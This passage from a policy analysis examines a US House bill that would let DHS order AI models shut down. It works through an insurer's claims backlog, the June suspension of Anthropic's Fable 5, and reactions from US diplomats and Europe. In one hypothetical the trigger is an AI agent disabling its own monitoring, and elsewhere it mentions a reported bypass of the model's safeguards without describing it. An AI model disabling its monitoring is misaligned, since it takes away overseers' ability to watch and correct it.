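The other protections are factors that DHS must consider when it writes its rules, including a graduated response, a switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the House draft does not repeat that last requirement in its section on emergency orders, so the Secretary would not have to check which hospitals or power companies were using a model before shutting it down.

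The proportionality rule does not clearly fill this gap, because it requires an order to be proportionate to the incident but doesn't mention the harm the order might do. A sensible Secretary would weigh both, and a court might well find it unreasonable to ignore an obvious danger to patients. But the draft lets only the AI company challenge an order, so the hospital would have to rely on its supplier to raise the point. Congress could fix much of this by copying the words about critical infrastructure into the section on orders.

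### An insurer whose model slows down, then stops

Suppose an insurer receives 6,000 claims a day and its AI agents, which all use one covered model, can process 8,000. An agent at an unrelated company disables its monitoring, and DHS orders the developer to run the model at half speed for everyone. (Throttling is not one of the four actions the draft lists for an order, but the list is probably not exhaustive.) The insurer's agents can then process only 4,000 claims a day, so after three days it has a backlog of 6,000.

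On Thursday DHS decides the slowdown has not worked and orders a suspension. If it lasts 18 days, about as long as Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 in June, the backlog grows by 108,000 claims to 114,000. When the model comes back, the agents can clear only 2,000 old claims a day on top of the new ones, so some customers wait up to 57 more days.

Now suppose that, after two days of testing, the insurer can switch to an older model that processes 5,000 claims a day. The backlog peaks at 34,000 claims and takes 17 days to clear. The older model is worse at the job, but it reduces the backlog by 70%.

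The insurer cannot count on this, because the draft does not say whether an order against one version of a model could cover the others. A rival company's model would be safer in that respect, but the insurer would have to pay to keep it ready, and the rival might run short of computing power if thousands of businesses switched at once.

A slowdown also carries risks. If an agent times out after paying a claim but before recording the payment, it may pay the claim twice. A business would need to plan for its agents stopping halfway through a task, as well as for losing them altogether.

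### What users lost in June

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's other models kept running. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners |
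| 12 June | All customers lost both models |
| 26 June | The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back |
| 30 June | The government lifted the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow |

Most customers had had Fable 5 for only three days when they lost it. Probably few of them had built anything important on it, and all of them could go back to the model they had used the week before. This was close to the mildest shutdown possible. An order against a model that businesses had relied on for a year could do far more damage, particularly if it also covered older versions.

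When customers regained access to Fable 5, it also had a new filter, which Anthropic had added to satisfy the government. The filter blocks the reported way around the model's safeguards more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic built this fallback for single requests, but it suggests that a company could also move customers to an earlier version during a shutdown, an option the draft asks DHS to consider.

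The best evidence on whether customers left comes from Ramp, a payments company that tracks spending by 70,000 businesses. The Financial Times reported its figures in August, and 赵's *AI商业模式遭冲击* summarised them for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The suspension slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but its annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Analysts and investors said fear of further restrictions had faded and customers now cared more about price and performance.

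Fable 5 sold poorly, accounting for only about 11% of what these businesses spent on Anthropic's products. The main reasons seem to be that it was expensive and that older models were good enough for most work. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed data retention rules that the Trump administration had imposed. Customers may mind permanent rules like these more than an outage of less than three weeks.

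These figures are reassuring for supporters of the bill, but they are limited evidence. The model had been out for only three days, so it had few loyal customers to lose, and spending data don't show how many businesses quietly arranged a second supplier. Ramp is an American company, so its data are also a poor guide to buyers abroad, who had more reason to be alarmed.

### The cable on "kill switch" talk

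On 16 July, a week before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent US diplomats a cable about the foreign reaction to Washington's new controls on AI. *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*, a Reuters report republished by The Jerusalem Post, quotes the cable at length. The cable said there is "no government 'magic button'" and told diplomats to answer talk of a "kill switch" by saying that pausing narrow uses of a technology, or asking for 30 days of testing before release, does not amount to one.

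The cable did not mention Anthropic or the June directive, but foreign governments plainly had the directive in mind. The US government had effectively taken two models away from the whole world within hours, which went further than pausing a narrow use. The bill then made the diplomats' job harder, because they would have to keep denying that Washington had a kill switch while Congress considered a bill with those words in its title.

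Rubio also asked diplomats to oppose "digital sovereignty" measures, such as rules that make American companies keep data or equipment in the country where they operate. He wanted them to present American AI as the best available and describe building a rival from scratch as a waste of money. The cable's line on AI infrastructure built by American companies was "They build it. It's yours." That promise is doubtful if the infrastructure runs a model that an American company must be able to shut down, and the draft doesn't limit an order to users or servers in the United States.

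The Act also gives other countries no say. DHS does not have to consult the Secretary of State or any ally before it issues an order. A foreign government would be entitled to notice only if it operated or used the model itself. If only its hospitals or banks used the model, it might learn of the order from them.

### Europe's answer to June

European officials objected to the cut-off and to being treated differently from Americans. Euronews (2026) reported that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said such measures should not discriminate against partners and that the Commission was looking at the practical consequences for European users. The way the government lifted the controls probably made matters worse. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos back first. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners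 on 30 June.

Others concluded that Europe should depend less on the United States. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the episode "underlines the need" to do so, according to China Daily (2026). Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament's largest group, told Reuters that Europe could not keep building on access that "can be switched off overnight by a foreign government". Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had always known about their dependence but "never really felt" it.

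The events of June strengthened a campaign that was already under way, but it is harder to find a policy that resulted from them. The Commission published its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers cloud computing, AI and semiconductors, on 3 June, nine days before the directive. The liberal Renew Europe group had also asked for a parliamentary debate on the subject, which took place just after the cut-off. In a press release the day before the debate, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (Aziz-Rohlje, 2026), the group condemned the decision and called for faster investment.

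*Dependence Day* (2026), a short note published by the French AI and Digital Council three days after the suspension, is the clearest document to cite it. The council called the suspension a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal and proposed more European autonomy. The council is an advisory body, so its proposal did not commit France to anything. It is unclear whether any government has since adopted a policy because of the suspension or Lieu's bill.

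Dependence on American models is also hard to end. Szczepanski (2026) wrote in *Fable 5* that Europe has plenty of strategies and plans but lacks the technology that would free it from decisions made elsewhere. The Decoder reported that European researchers disagreed about what to do. Some wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought that Europe could not catch up and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

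A contract with an AI company would not help much against a DHS order, since the company would have to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. A trade agreement between governments might help if the United States agreed to consult its partners first or to treat their users like its own. The draft allows DHS to do both but requires neither.

### Would written rules keep buyers?

O'Grady, the analyst who compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, worries about its effect on foreign buyers, and Politico linked the bill to other governments' growing wariness of Washington's control over AI. The counterargument is that buyers already face this risk, and with a law they would at least know when to expect it. Anthropic took a similar view before the bill existed, when it restored Fable 5 and asked for rules "codified in strong regulation" and a "durable, transparent process".

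The reply is partly right for business customers. Under the bill, they would know who could give an order, what kinds of incident could lead to one, and that someone should notify them. They could write this into their contracts and emergency plans. But they would not know how long an outage might last, and the broad definition of loss of control makes it hard to estimate how often one might happen. They would still have to prepare for an outage of unknown length, much as they should now.

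The reply is less convincing for foreign governments, which worry about more than unpredictability. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told Reuters that he sympathised with the safety reasons for the June controls, but that European partners feared the United States would use their reliance on its models "as an economic weapon". The bill would give them some protection by requiring a covered incident, so DHS could not issue an order just to win a trade dispute. However, it would leave the Commerce Department free to impose export controls like those in June, which singled out foreigners.

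The bill alone would probably not drive many buyers away. They stayed with American models after the government acted in June without warning or published rules, and most have few equally good alternatives. Over time, governments are more likely to put more public money into their own suppliers, and large companies are more likely to avoid relying on a single supplier.

Buyers who want a model that no government can switch off can already download one with open weights and run it themselves. Some of these models are Chinese, and TechRepublic notes that nearly 200 American start-ups have urged Washington not to ban them, so American companies are interested too. The bill would give such buyers another reason to choose these models, which it does not effectively reach.
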